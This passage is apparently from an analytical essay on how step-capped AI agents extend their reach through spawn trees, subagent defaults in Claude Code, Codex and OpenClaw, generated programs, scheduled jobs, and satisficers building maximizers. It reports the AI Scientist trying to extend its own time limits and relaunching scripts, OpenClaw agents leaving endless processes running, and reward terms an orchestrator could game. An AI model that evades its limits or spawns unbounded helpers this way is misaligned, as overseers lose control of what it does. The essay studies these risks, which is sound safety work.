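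Most moves were easy, but at n = 12 o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time, usually because it lost count in a long row of identical checkers when writing out the new position. Voting cannot fix this, because extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right (p = 0.4), the right answer has a 23% chance of winning under the formula with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10. Later calls don't catch the error, since the next call sees only the position it receives.

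Pushkin and Abbé got further by letting the model write out eight moves at a time whenever single-move answers disagreed, and by comparing predictions that started from neighbouring positions. This method solved n = 12 in 56% of runs and n = 13 in 76%. At n = 12 it used over four times as many tokens as voting on single moves. A strict cap on lookahead would have ruled out the method that got past the hard moves, but an eight-move cap would have allowed it, and the chain would still have consisted of short calls.

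Errors in less tidy work may be even harder to predict. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call the assumption of independent errors the textbook picture and cite Vending-Bench as an exception. In that test, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. They report that capable models make a profit in most runs, but that every model has some runs in which it falls into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovers. These breakdowns have no clear link to the context window filling up, so restarting with a fresh context might not prevent them.

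### Letting agents divide the work

Someone still has to divide a long job into steps, and for the Towers of Hanoi the researchers did this themselves. Meyerson and colleagues leave automating it to future work. They suggest treating the creation of each subtask as a step with its own vote. This is harder than voting on moves, because two good plans may not match word for word, different kinds of step have different error rates, and nobody knows in advance how many steps there will be.

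Meyerson and colleagues tried a small version of this on the multiplication of large numbers. One kind of agent split a problem into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the answers, and the system repeated this on each part until it reached a depth limit or a problem that needed no further splitting. Other agents solved the smallest problems, and others voted on the proposed splits and on the combined answers. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones, outperforming a single agent. They call this promising, but multiplication is another task with well-known ways to divide it. They leave open whether some important problems have no suitable division, or none that anyone could find with a practical amount of computing.

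There is evidence that agents often divide work badly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) classifies the failures of agents on long tasks, including cases in which an agent understands the overall goal but breaks it into steps that are wrong, incomplete or in a poor order. Long tasks make this worse because later steps depend on earlier ones and there are fewer ways to recover later. Voting on each step would not help much if the steps were the wrong ones. For now, the case that bounded calls add up to a long pursuit is strongest when a person or a known method supplies the plan.

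Meyerson and colleagues believe that dividing work this finely would make AI safer. An agent with one narrow task needs little information and little access, which makes it easier to contain and audit. Small models can handle most of the steps, and agents that run separately have less opportunity to collude. These are good reasons to worry less about what any one agent might do. But dividing the work offers less protection against a harmful plan whose steps all look harmless, because the plan is in the procedure and the code that runs the loop. An auditor who read a single answer from the Hanoi run could check that the move was legal, but would have to read the procedure and the code to learn the purpose of the million moves.

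## Helper agents and the size of the spawn tree

In the Hanoi experiment, ordinary code started each call, but an agent that can start subagents can meet all three conditions for a long pursuit by itself. Its instruction to the subagent carries information forward, its request triggers the next run, and the new run usually has a fresh allowance of steps. The agent can also start several runs at once. If those runs can start others, the work can grow much faster than in a chain.

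### What a subagent inherits

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, normally starts with a fresh context window. This contains the parent's instruction, the subagent's own standing instructions and, in most cases, the project's instruction files. A fork is a subagent that instead starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation.

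A subagent usually gets the parent's powers even though it lacks the parent's context. By default, Claude Code gives it the same model, the same permission settings and most of the same tools. If the user has told the main agent to skip permission prompts, the subagent skips them too, even if its own definition sets a stricter mode. According to OpenAI, Codex also reapplies the parent's current approval and sandbox choices when it starts a child, even if the child's configuration file sets different defaults. Subagents don't get every power, however. For example, Claude Code removes the tool for scheduling a later wake-up from every subagent except a fork.

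A subagent does not inherit its parent's step count. Users can optionally limit the number of turns a Claude Code subagent takes, but reaching the limit may not end the work. The scaffold marks the subagent's report as partial, and the parent can resume the subagent with its history intact. The subagent's requests do count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation, so those limits are one form of budget shared across the tree.

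In a deep tree, the first agent receives little information about what happened at the bottom. *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, from the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, explains that each parent agent combines the reports of its direct children before reporting to its own parent. No agent receives reports from further down, so a person who reads only the main conversation sees a summary of summaries. They can still stop the work, because cancelling an agent also cancels its descendants.

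### Counting the agents

Suppose every agent starts b children, and the tree ends d levels below the first agent. There is one agent at the top, then b, then b², and so on down to b^d. The total is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d

Multiplying both sides by b gives

bN = b + b² + … + b^(d+1)

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels everything except two terms, leaving bN − N = b^(d+1) − 1. For b greater than 1, this means that

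N = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

If each agent may take c steps, the tree may take c × N. With five children per agent and a cap of 50 steps each, the totals are:

| Depth (d) | Agents | Steps allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 6 | 300 |
| 2 | 31 | 1,550 |
| 3 | 156 | 7,800 |
| 4 | 781 | 39,050 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 195,300 |

By comparison, a tree with six children at depth 1 has only 7 agents, including the parent, and takes 350 steps. The website agent, running once a day for 50 steps, would need almost eleven years to take 195,300 steps, whereas the tree could take that many from a single morning's run without any agent exceeding its cap.

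About 80% of the agents in the largest tree are in its bottom level, so removing that level cuts the total by a factor of five. If starting a subagent takes one step, delegation uses 3,905 steps across the whole tree, only 2% of the steps allowed.

Real trees may be much smaller, since an agent that can delegate often doesn't. If each agent starts R children on average, the expected number of agents at level k is R^k. When R is below 1, the expected total is at most 1/(1 − R), however deep the tree is allowed to go. A particular tree can still be far larger than the average.

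*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies this to the agents that can do irreversible damage. A subagent working on a copy of the code with no network access uses compute but can't break the live site. The risk comes from agents with authority to act, for example by deploying code. Suppose each agent with authority starts five helpers, and one in ten of them also receives authority. R is then 0.5, and the expected total number of agents with authority is two, including the first. If three in ten receive it, R is 1.5, and their number may grow without end.

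Wang's model gives each agent with authority the same small, independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. When R is below 1, the chance of at least one catastrophe is roughly p/(1 − R), or 2p in the first case. When R is above 1, making the agents more reliable cannot reduce the overall risk below a certain level, because an endless tree will eventually contain a failure.

Capping the depth removes that floor, but the risk can still be high. If all 3,906 agents in the earlier example had authority, and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 32%. With seven agents it would be 0.07%. Agents that share a model are unlikely to fail independently, and Wang shows that a common defect creates a separate risk floor. The results come from mathematics and synthetic studies, and Wang says they do not estimate the safety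 of deployed agents.

### Depth, concurrency and total number

A cap on depth limits the number of levels (d) but not the number of children each parent starts (b). With a limit of three levels below the root, a tree in which every parent starts 20 children has 8,421 agents, more than twice as many as the five-level example.

A cap on simultaneous agents doesn't limit the total number, because a new agent can start whenever an old one finishes. With 20 places and subagents that take ten minutes each, a system could run 2,880 subagents a day. Such a cap protects the computer from overload and slows spending. Running the 3,906-agent tree 20 subagents at a time would take at least as long as about 9,800 consecutive steps, but every step in the tree could still happen.

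Capping the total number of agents limits the total steps in a run, provided each agent also has a firm step limit. With at most 100 agents and 50 steps each, a run can take at most 5,000 steps, whatever the shape of the spawn tree. A run can exceed that total if a parent can resume a subagent that has reached its limit, because the subagent gets more steps without adding to the number of agents.

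A cap on children per parent can count every child the parent ever starts or only those currently active. Combined with a depth cap, the first kind limits the whole tree to the size given by the formula. The second kind applies that limit only to the number of agents that exist at one time, not to the total over the life of the tree.

### What current products allow

These defaults change quickly. Until June 2026, a Claude Code subagent couldn't start another subagent. Anthropic announced nesting in its release notes for 8–12 June, with a cap of five levels. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a guide from a company that sells add-ons for the product, noted that users had no setting to change the cap and that nobody had specified whether the five levels included the main agent. With five children per agent, a full tree has 781 agents if the main agent counts as a level and 3,906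 if it doesn't.

Claude Code gained settings for nesting depth and the number of simultaneous agents on 21 July, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026). Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reported that the same release turned nesting off by default and allowed 20 subagents at once, to stop a single message from starting an unlimited number of background agents. By 23 November nesting was on again, with a default limit of three layers below the main conversation. Anthropic kept the cap of 20 and stated that the total number of subagents in a session had no limit. The cap of 20 can be exceeded, because resuming a finished subagent takes up a place without checking whether one is free.

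A cap also depends on the code that enforces it. One Claude Code release fixed a bug that had let foreground subagents nest without limit, while background subagents were capped at five levels.

Codex began with tighter defaults. Its max_depth setting was 1, so a subagent couldn't start others, and max_threads allowed six open agent threads at once. OpenAI still listed both values on 17 June 2026. It advised keeping the depth at 1 unless a user needed more, because a broad instruction to delegate could otherwise be repeated at every level and multiply the cost. As of 22 November, OpenAI's multi-agent feature for software developers instead allowed three active subagents by default across the whole tree, with no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of subagents.

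OpenClaw's defaults on 9 September 2026 matched the larger example above. Its maxSpawnDepth and maxChildrenPerAgent were both 5, but maxChildrenPerAgent counted only active children. A global cap allowed at most eight subagents to run at once. Operators could also set a time limit for spawned runs, or remove it by setting it to zero.

| Product | Date of values | Default depth | Default number at once | Default total |
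| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 23 November 2026 | 3 | 20 | No limit |
| Codex | 17 June 2026 | 1 | 6 | None listed |
| OpenAI multi-agent feature | 22 November 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 | No fixed limit |
| OpenClaw | 9 September 2026 | 5 | 8 overall, 5 per parent | None listed |

The products differ widely in how deep a tree they allow, but none has a documented default cap on the total number of agents. Their defaults therefore limit the shape and speed of a tree more than the amount of work it can do.

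### Training a model to delegate

Developers have also begun to train models to manage helpers. The best-documented example is Agent Swarm, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with its Kimi K2.5 model on 27 January 2026. One agent, the orchestrator, divides a task and creates subagents to work on the parts in parallel. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the orchestrator to a football coach and the subagents to players. Training changes only the orchestrator, so any improvement in the result has to come from how it divides and manages the work.

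*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the orchestrator's reward as

r = r_perf + λ₁r_parallel + λ₂r_finish

The first term scores the result of the task, the second rewards finishing faster than the same work would take in sequence, and the third rewards getting every subagent to finish. Early in training, the second and third terms encourage the orchestrator to try working in parallel. If they stayed, it could earn reward by starting subagents that the task didn't need, so their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training until only the result counts. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

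The first version could direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. KDnuggets' *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here's What I Found* dates the next increase to 20 April 2026, when Kimi K2.6 raised the limits to 300 subagents and about 4,000 steps. At those limits, each subagent averages about 13 steps, so the swarm's capacity comes from the number of subagents rather than from long runs by each one. The later K3 model also runs Agent Swarm, but Moonshot has published no higher figures for it.

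Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* claims that its system needs 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent on large searches. Critical steps are those on the longest path through the work, which determine how long a user waits. If an orchestrator takes 30 steps and runs 20 subagents in parallel, 19 of which take 15 steps and one of which takes 30, the tree takes 345 steps in total but only 60 critical ones. Fewer critical steps therefore don't mean less work. Running subagents in parallel also loosens a time limit, because the time a single agent needs for 60 steps is enough for this tree to take 345.

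Running more helpers doesn't guarantee a faster result. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer. The time saved depends on how well the orchestrator avoids repeated work and needless waiting.

Training of this kind complicates the argument that short episodes keep an agent's aims short-term. The orchestrator's reward depends on what the whole swarm achieves, including work done in many other runs. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) extends this to the subagents by training them together with the main agent on the final outcome. It divides the credit according to how much each subagent's report contributed. A subagent can then earn credit for a result that the main agent reaches after the subagent has stopped.

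## Generated programs that outlast or outplan their author

A cap on model calls can cover subagents, which make their own calls, but not a program such as the website agent's monitoring script, which makes none however long it runs.

### Program length and running time

A limit on how much text an agent may write does not limit how much work its programs can do, because a short program can run for a very long time. In most languages, two lines are enough to make a computer repeat an action until someone stops it. A program that stops by itself can also run for years. Five nested loops of a thousand repetitions each fit in six lines and carry out the innermost instruction 10^15 times, which takes about three years at ten million repetitions a second.

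Nobody can build a tool that correctly predicts, for every program, whether it will stop. This is the halting problem, and the proof goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If such a tool existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the tool predicts D will do, so the prediction is wrong.

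The proof rules out only a method that works on every program. Many programs are easy to judge, such as a loop that counts to 100 or a loop with no exit. Engineers can also restrict an agent to a language in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions. Every program in that language eventually stops, although the five nested loops would still be legal. The simplest solution is a timer, because an operating system can stop a program after an hour without predicting anything about it. But a timer can't distinguish a program that needed one more minute from one that would never have finished.

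Research systems that write and run their own experiments rely on timers. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes one whose generated programs averaged 506 lines. Each attempt at an experiment could go through several rounds of debugging, with at most 90 minutes of running time per round and six hours in total. The researchers made 250 attempts, so the programs could have run for a total of 1,500 hours without any attempt exceeding its limit. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that run studies with human participants. The coding agent sets its own time limit, up to a fixed ceiling. Such a ceiling works only if it is outside the code that the agent can edit and covers any processes that the program starts. Counting the program's work against the agent's budget would require separate accounting.

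Some generated programs follow a fixed policy without calling a model, some call a model in a loop, and some start later or keep running in the background. One program can combine these features.

### Programs with a fixed policy

The loop in the website agent's monitoring script extends the horizon, but the firm loses the ability to notice when the rule no longer fits. The script checks the site every five minutes, so if the disk filled up one night, it might restart the server 96 times in eight hours. A competent administrator would have looked at the disk after the second or third attempt.

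A fixed program can also plan further ahead than the agent that wrote it. Suppose an agent that can plan only three moves ahead has to cross an open 100-by-100 grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving in any of four directions. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the task, nothing else earns anything, and the discount γ is 0.99. At the start, the agent compares 4³ = 64 sequences of moves. None of them reaches the goal, so all are worth zero and the agent has no reason to prefer any direction.

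The agent could instead write a dozen lines of value iteration, a standard method for calculating the value function V. The program starts with V = 0 for all 10,000 squares. It then gives each square s a new value, based on the old values of its neighbours:

V(s) ← the highest value of r(s,a) + γV(s′) over the four actions a

A sweep is one pass over all the squares. After one sweep, the squares next to the goal have a value of 1. After two, the squares two moves away have a value of 0.99, and after k sweeps the table holds the best reward the agent can get within k moves. The far corner is 198 moves from the goal, so 200 sweeps are enough to give every square its correct value. The corner's value is 0.99^197, or about 0.14. The agent can then reach the goal from any square by looking one move ahead and choosing the action with the highest r + γV.

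The program evaluates four actions in each of 10,000 squares and repeats this sweep 200 times, for a total of 8 million evaluations. The scaffold counts all of this as one tool call. An ordinary computer would finish within seconds, so a time limit long enough for routine tests wouldn't stop it. Value iteration reuses the values it has already calculated, so the program doesn't have to compare every sequence of 200 moves, which would be infeasible because there are about 10^120 of them. Changing 200 sweeps to 2,000 would take one more character in the program and add 72 million evaluations.

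The agent stays within its cap of three moves but acts on a plan that covers 198. It has to give the program a complete description of the grid, including where each move leads and what it earns, because the program optimizes the route for that description. If the agent left out a hole in the floor, the program might choose a route through it. Complete descriptions are also rare outside games. A website with 20 components that could each be working, faulty or switched off would have about 3.5 billion possible states. With four actions available in each state, 200 sweeps through all the states would take about 2.8 trillion evaluations.

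### Programs that call a model

A program can recover some judgement by calling a model when its fixed rules don't cover a case, as in the workflows that *Building an internal agent* describes. The program's loop triggers each call, its variables carry state between calls, and each call can begin with a fresh context window. However, each call only has to answer the question in its prompt, without considering whether the program's prompts contain the right questions.

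*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses this arrangement to handle inputs longer than a model's context window. Its scaffold stores the input as a variable in a programming environment and gives the main model only basic facts about it, such as its length, a short extract from the beginning and instructions for reaching the rest. The main model writes code that examines the text, splits it and calls a model on the pieces, often in a loop. The code stores the results in more variables. The main model sees only a shortened version of whatever the code prints, and then writes more code. The run ends when the code fills in a variable reserved for the final answer.

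In ordinary delegation, an agent has to write an instruction for each subagent, so the length of its output limits how many it can start. A loop removes that limit. A line or two of code can call a model on each of 1,000 records, and barely more code can call it on all 499,500 pairs. Zhang and colleagues point out that if each turn adds c tokens to a context window of K tokens, the main model can take at most K/c turns, but each turn can launch any number of further calls. GPT-5's window in these tests was 272,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens a turn, that allows 136 turns, and if each turn launched 1,000 calls, the run would make 136,000 calls.

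The main tests used GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini handling the calls made by GPT-5's code. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Task | Input length (tokens) | GPT-5 alone | With code but no further model calls | With code that calls a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a body of software | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 (\$0.13) | 58.0 (\$0.18) | 62.0 (\$0.11) |
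| Research across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 (input too long) | 88.0 (\$0.44) | 91.3 (\$0.99) |
| Labelling and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 (\$0.14) | 36.0 (\$0.37) | 56.0 (\$0.43) |
| Comparing pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 (\$0.16) | 43.9 (\$0.69) | 58.0 (\$0.33) |

On the document task, nearly all of the gain came from letting code search the text. OpenCode, an existing coding agent, scored 94.0 with the same documents in a file. The extra model calls mattered more when the answer depended on almost every entry, because without them the code had to use keyword rules. On the pair-comparison task, the score rose to 76.0 when the called models could write code and make calls of their own, up to three levels deep.

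Costs varied widely between runs. Zhang and colleagues report that the median run cost less than the median run of the model alone, but a few runs in which the system struggled to find an answer raised the average. On the labelling task with two levels of calls, the average cost was \$1.10 and the standard deviation was \$3.25. They list "exploding sub-call costs" as a possible side effect for future work to solve, and consider guardrails for these systems highly underexplored.

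Code of this kind can also lengthen a chain of reasoning. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of a set of problems with interdependent parts. It solved 50.6% when it could write code that called a model, and 65.6% when the prompt also hinted at how to divide the problem. With code but no hints, its success rate rose from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics. The benefit of the hints is consistent with the Towers of Hanoi results, where the researchers supplied the procedure.

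More levels of calls don't reliably help. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Qwen3-Coder, it often made syntax errors, and letting the models it called write code too spread the problem. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent reproduction, tried the method with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found no improvement from a second level on either of its two tasks. Both models scored 100 on the first, a simple search task, when they read the text directly, but DeepSeek's score fell to 85 with one level of calls and 70 with two. On the second, a labelling task, one level raised DeepSeek's score from 0 to 42.1 and lowered Kimi's from 86.6 to 60.0.

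The gains can be much larger in theory. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) considers an idealized model whose context window grows as a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square. The model can solve only polynomial-time problems in a single context, but it can solve exponential-time problems if its recursive calls go deep enough. If the depth is fixed, it gains no more than it could by summarizing its own context, so a cap on depth would restrict which problems such a system could solve.

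### Programs that start later or keep running

An operating system can start a program at a set time (a cron job) or keep one running in the background. The scheduler extends the agent's horizon because it can start the program after the agent has stopped. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw and similar agents as always-on processes that keep their access to credentials, files and outside services, and that take on jobs such as scheduling subtasks. OpenClaw also has a "heartbeat", which by default starts a new agent turn every 30 minutes, or 17,520 times a year, to work through a checklist.

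The judgement most easily lost when a job runs on a schedule is whether anyone still wants the work done. Suppose that in March the website agent schedules a monthly deletion of old logs. In June the firm discovers a fraud and needs those logs as evidence, but on 1 July the job deletes them. An administrator deleting the logs by hand would probably have known to wait. Scheduling an agent instead of a fixed script would restore some judgement, but the new agent would know about the fraud only if somebody had recorded it where the agent would look.

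An early case of runaway programs came from the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in August 2024. The system used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024), its developers' own account, reports that it ran with minimal sandboxing. In one run, the system wrote an experiment script that relaunched itself, and the processes multiplied until a person intervened. In another, it changed the code to save data so often that the files took up nearly a terabyte. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

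An ordinary programming error could have caused the runaway script, so that incident is weak evidence of a long-term aim. The attempts to lengthen the time limit are more telling, because the system tried to change the constraint instead of meeting it. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that capable optimizers treat guardrails as one more part of the environment to exploit. Such collections select for surprise, so they can't show how often this happens. The developers of the AI Scientist recommended strict sandboxing, with limits on storage and internet access. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which describes later versions, reports that one had a two-hour limit on experiments and another restricted generated code to files in that run's own directories.

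*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents ran around the clock on their own virtual machines, with permission to run any command. When a researcher who was not its owner asked one agent to monitor a file, it started two background scripts that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. The agent correctly warned of wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left the two existing scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

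In another test, a researcher asked two agents to keep replying to each other. They designed a protocol for coordinating their work, and one set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. The two published versions differ on how long the exchange lasted. The February text of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The version on the project's website, which links to the logs, reports that it lasted about an hour before the agents stopped their own relay jobs. Both versions report the two endless scripts and the indefinite message check.

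Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, not to measure how common they are, and their setup went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent. In an earlier test, the same agent was asked to check for changed files until there were none, but it waited about three minutes and stopped. The agents also rarely scheduled jobs unless their owner told them to, and they usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. In the tests that left processes running, a person had asked for the monitoring or the conversation, and the agent had set it up with no end point.

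## The case that a satisficer has reason to build a maximizer

If the agent crossing the 100-by-100 grid had needed only an adequate route, its value-iteration program would still have found the best one. Writing the program to stop at an adequate route would have saved the agent no effort. An agent with a modest aim can therefore build something that optimizes hard because that is a convenient way to do the job.

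A satisficer settles for any option that reaches its threshold, while a maximizer may go to extremes for a tiny gain. The economist Herbert Simon described satisficing in the 1950s as a way of making decisions. It is a natural safety measure for an AI agent because it would limit how hard the agent tries, much as a step cap limits how long it works. But that limit might not hold once the agent can rewrite its own code or build other agents.

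### Armstrong's inequality

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, that a satisficer would not remain one. His example is a satisficer that values every paperclip equally and has a threshold of 9 expected paperclips. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, the expected number is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it stops there and doesn't make more or keep recounting the ones it has.

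Armstrong then compares two worlds that differ only in how an agent A makes decisions. With U for utility and E for expected value,

E(U, if A maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if A satisfices U)

The maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility. The satisficer sometimes makes a different decision, which has the same or lower expected utility.

Suppose a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold. It could carry out that strategy, or it could rewrite itself as a maximizer and let the maximizer choose what to do. By the inequality, the maximizer does at least as well, so rewriting itself also reaches the threshold. If the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier option. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless designers manage to ban every variant of this step.

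He allows one exception, for cases where other agents might punish A for being a maximizer. The comparison also assumes that the maximizer has the same utility function, knowledge and skill as the satisficer it replaces. An agent that writes a maximizer with a bug or a slightly wrong version of U could end up with less than if it had done the work itself. The inequality doesn't cover that case, which is the more likely one for an agent that writes code in a hurry.

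### The game show

The LessWrong user BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to change. Sally the Satisficer has a threshold of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down.

BruceyB assumes that Sally would accept the 9, because it meets her threshold. The table also covers the case where she picks at random between the two acceptable prizes.

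| What Sally does if she wins the toss | Loses | Wins (average) | Expected paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the first good enough prize | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Picks one of the two prizes at random | 8 | 9.5 | 8.75 |
| Maximizes | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Before the toss, only maximizing reaches her threshold, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

The example works only if the losing prize is at least 8 and less than 9. With a losing prize of 9, Sally has no reason to change, and with 7, even a maximizer expects only 8.5.

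Sally also needs only a commitment to refuse the first prize, not a general urge to maximize. Commenters on the post pointed out that if she chose a whole strategy before the toss and stuck to it, she could refuse the 9 without rewriting anything. Armstrong accepted this but concluded that a satisficer of that sort would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. He added that if it couldn't work out every good strategy in advance, it might turn itself into a maximizer as a precaution. Another commenter replied that such an agent would still be closer to the original satisficer, because whenever several strategies reach the threshold, it can choose among them as it did before.

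### How much the arguments establish

Armstrong's title attributes a desire to satisficers, but the arguments support claims of quite different strength:

- **Satisficing permits building a maximizer.** This follows from the inequality, provided that some strategy reaches the threshold and the agent can build a faithful maximizer without losing utility by doing so.
- **Building one is often the easiest way to reach the threshold.** This depends on how hard the task is compared with building something to do it. Armstrong has in mind a self-improving agent, for which rewriting itself is easy. One commenter thought the main danger was a helper, since building a maximizing, resource-gathering "minion" would fairly often be a simple and effective way to satisfice. Neither of them had measurements, and ease matters only to an agent that prefers easy plans.
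- **Building one is sometimes the only way.** The game show establishes this for one contrived case, if Sally's choice is between staying as she is and becoming a maximizer.

A per-episode limit could make delegation necessary more often. If a repair takes 60 steps and the website agent is limited to 50, the agent can't reach its threshold by doing the repair itself, so something else has to finish it, possibly an ordinary script with no tendency to maximize anything.

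### Consistent but not stable

The LessWrong page *reflective stability* defines the property that satisficers lack. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when building a successor or changing its own code, it will build only successors that think as it does in that respect. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in its goal, because it would try to build only agents with the same goal. Reflective consistency is weaker, since the agent must approve of successors like itself but may approve of other kinds too.

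A satisficer is consistent but not stable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why in *Other-izing*, an article on Arbital, a website he helped create. A satisficer approves any policy with an expected utility of at least θ. It therefore approves of building another satisficer that it expects to reach θ, but it also approves of building a maximizer if it expects that to reach θ. The same problem affects a "meliorizer", an agent that keeps its current policy until it finds a better one, because becoming a maximizer may well be a better policy.

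Yudkowsky's second complaint about satisficers is that they can be needlessly wasteful. If θ is 0.95 and the agent has a policy worth 0.98, it could also accept a plan that follows that policy but has up to a 3% chance of switching to one worth nothing.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* extends the argument to agents that can't rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI to paint one car pink. Ideally it paints the car and stops, but an agent makes many small choices along the way, and at each one a maximizing step may be as easy as a mild one. For example, once a program has sorted plans by score, taking the top one needs no more code than taking any plan above a threshold. Even a thermostat optimizes a little, because it pushes the temperature around it towards a chosen value.

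Limiting effort doesn't remove the problem. Yudkowsky observes that a sufficiently capable human who wanted to avoid work might eventually build an AI to do it, because that takes only a bounded amount of effort. A step cap has the same weakness, since it leaves plenty of room to write a short optimizing program. Yudkowsky suggests that building a second agent should count as a mild solution only if the second agent is equally mild. Enforcing this would require measuring how hard the second agent optimizes as well as how hard its builder worked.

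Nobody in this debate ran an experiment. Yudkowsky thought the problem would be hard to demonstrate in the machine learning systems of the time or to represent faithfully in a toy example, and he expected most progress to come from theory about idealized agents. Language-model agents can now write the helpers he described, but they don't normally compare expected utilities with a fixed threshold, so the argument applies to them only by analogy.

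### Objections and replies

Several people who replied to Armstrong thought he had put the threshold in the wrong place. His satisficer checks whether the expected number of paperclips reaches 9, so it would accept a gamble with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10. Most people would expect a satisficer to prefer nine paperclips for certain. An agent does prefer them if the threshold applies to each outcome before averaging:

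E[min(paperclips, 9)]

By this measure, the gamble is worth 9 × 10^−100, while nine guaranteed paperclips are worth 9. The agent would reject a paperclip maximizer as its replacement, because the maximizer would take the gamble.

The reply is that an agent that wants the highest possible value of this formula is already a maximizer, but its utility function has an upper limit. Armstrong and one of his critics eventually agreed that they were arguing about definitions, because under one definition satisficers tend to become maximizers and under the other they already are. The upper limit doesn't stop the agent from going to extremes. If the car-painting AI gets a utility of 1 for at least one pink car and 0 otherwise, it still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, and Yudkowsky warns that it could use ever more energy to raise the chance slightly.

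A related objection is that a satisficer would avoid risk and so would not want a successor that gambles. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of producing an astronomical number of paperclips and a 10% chance of producing none, while another is sure to produce 20. A maximizer takes the gamble. A satisficer whose threshold is an expected 9 paperclips has no preference, because both plans meet it. Armstrong agreed that a satisficer could be more cautious than a maximizer, but replied that this caution makes it worse at getting expected utility. An agent that requires a high probability of success would reject a helper that gambles, though it might still accept one that maximizes the probability of success.

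Another commenter asked why a satisficer already above its threshold would change. It wouldn't have to, but its expected utility depends on what it is going to do, and an agent that meets its threshold whatever it does has no reason to work at all. On a quiet morning, the website agent might expect the site to stay up without its help. When the disk fills up, it has to do something, and building a maximizer is then one of the acceptable options. Requiring the agent never to let its expected utility fall below the threshold wouldn't help either. Someone in the thread pointed out that the agent could then reach the threshold and blind itself or switch itself off, because an agent that learns nothing new never lowers its estimate.

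Optimizing also takes time and computing, and whether this gives a satisficer reason to avoid it depends on why the agent satisfices. The philosophy paper *We Are Optimizers* distinguishes two kinds of satisficing by the example of selling a house. An instrumental satisficer accepts a good enough offer because the time needed to keep looking is worth more elsewhere, which can be part of making the best use of limited time overall. A genuine satisficer would stop even if the time had no other use. An instrumental satisficer has a reason to avoid optimization that takes a lot of time or computing, but it is still a maximizer, and it would build a stronger optimizer whenever the gain outweighed the resources used.

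When an agent delegates, someone else may also supply many of the resources. If the website agent can make a repair in 40 steps by hand or six by writing a program, the program is the better choice by the agent's own count, even if it then keeps a server busy for a week. Counting the server time against the agent would change the comparison.

The most serious objection is that being allowed to do something isn't a reason to do it. A satisficer that could either repair the site itself or build a maximizer to do it is indifferent between the two, since both are good enough. Armstrong's inequality doesn't give it a reason to prefer the maximizer, because a satisficer puts no value on the extra utility. The choice then depends on something outside the satisficing rule, such as the order in which the agent thinks of plans, a preference for short programs, or chance.

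### What an undefined rule allows

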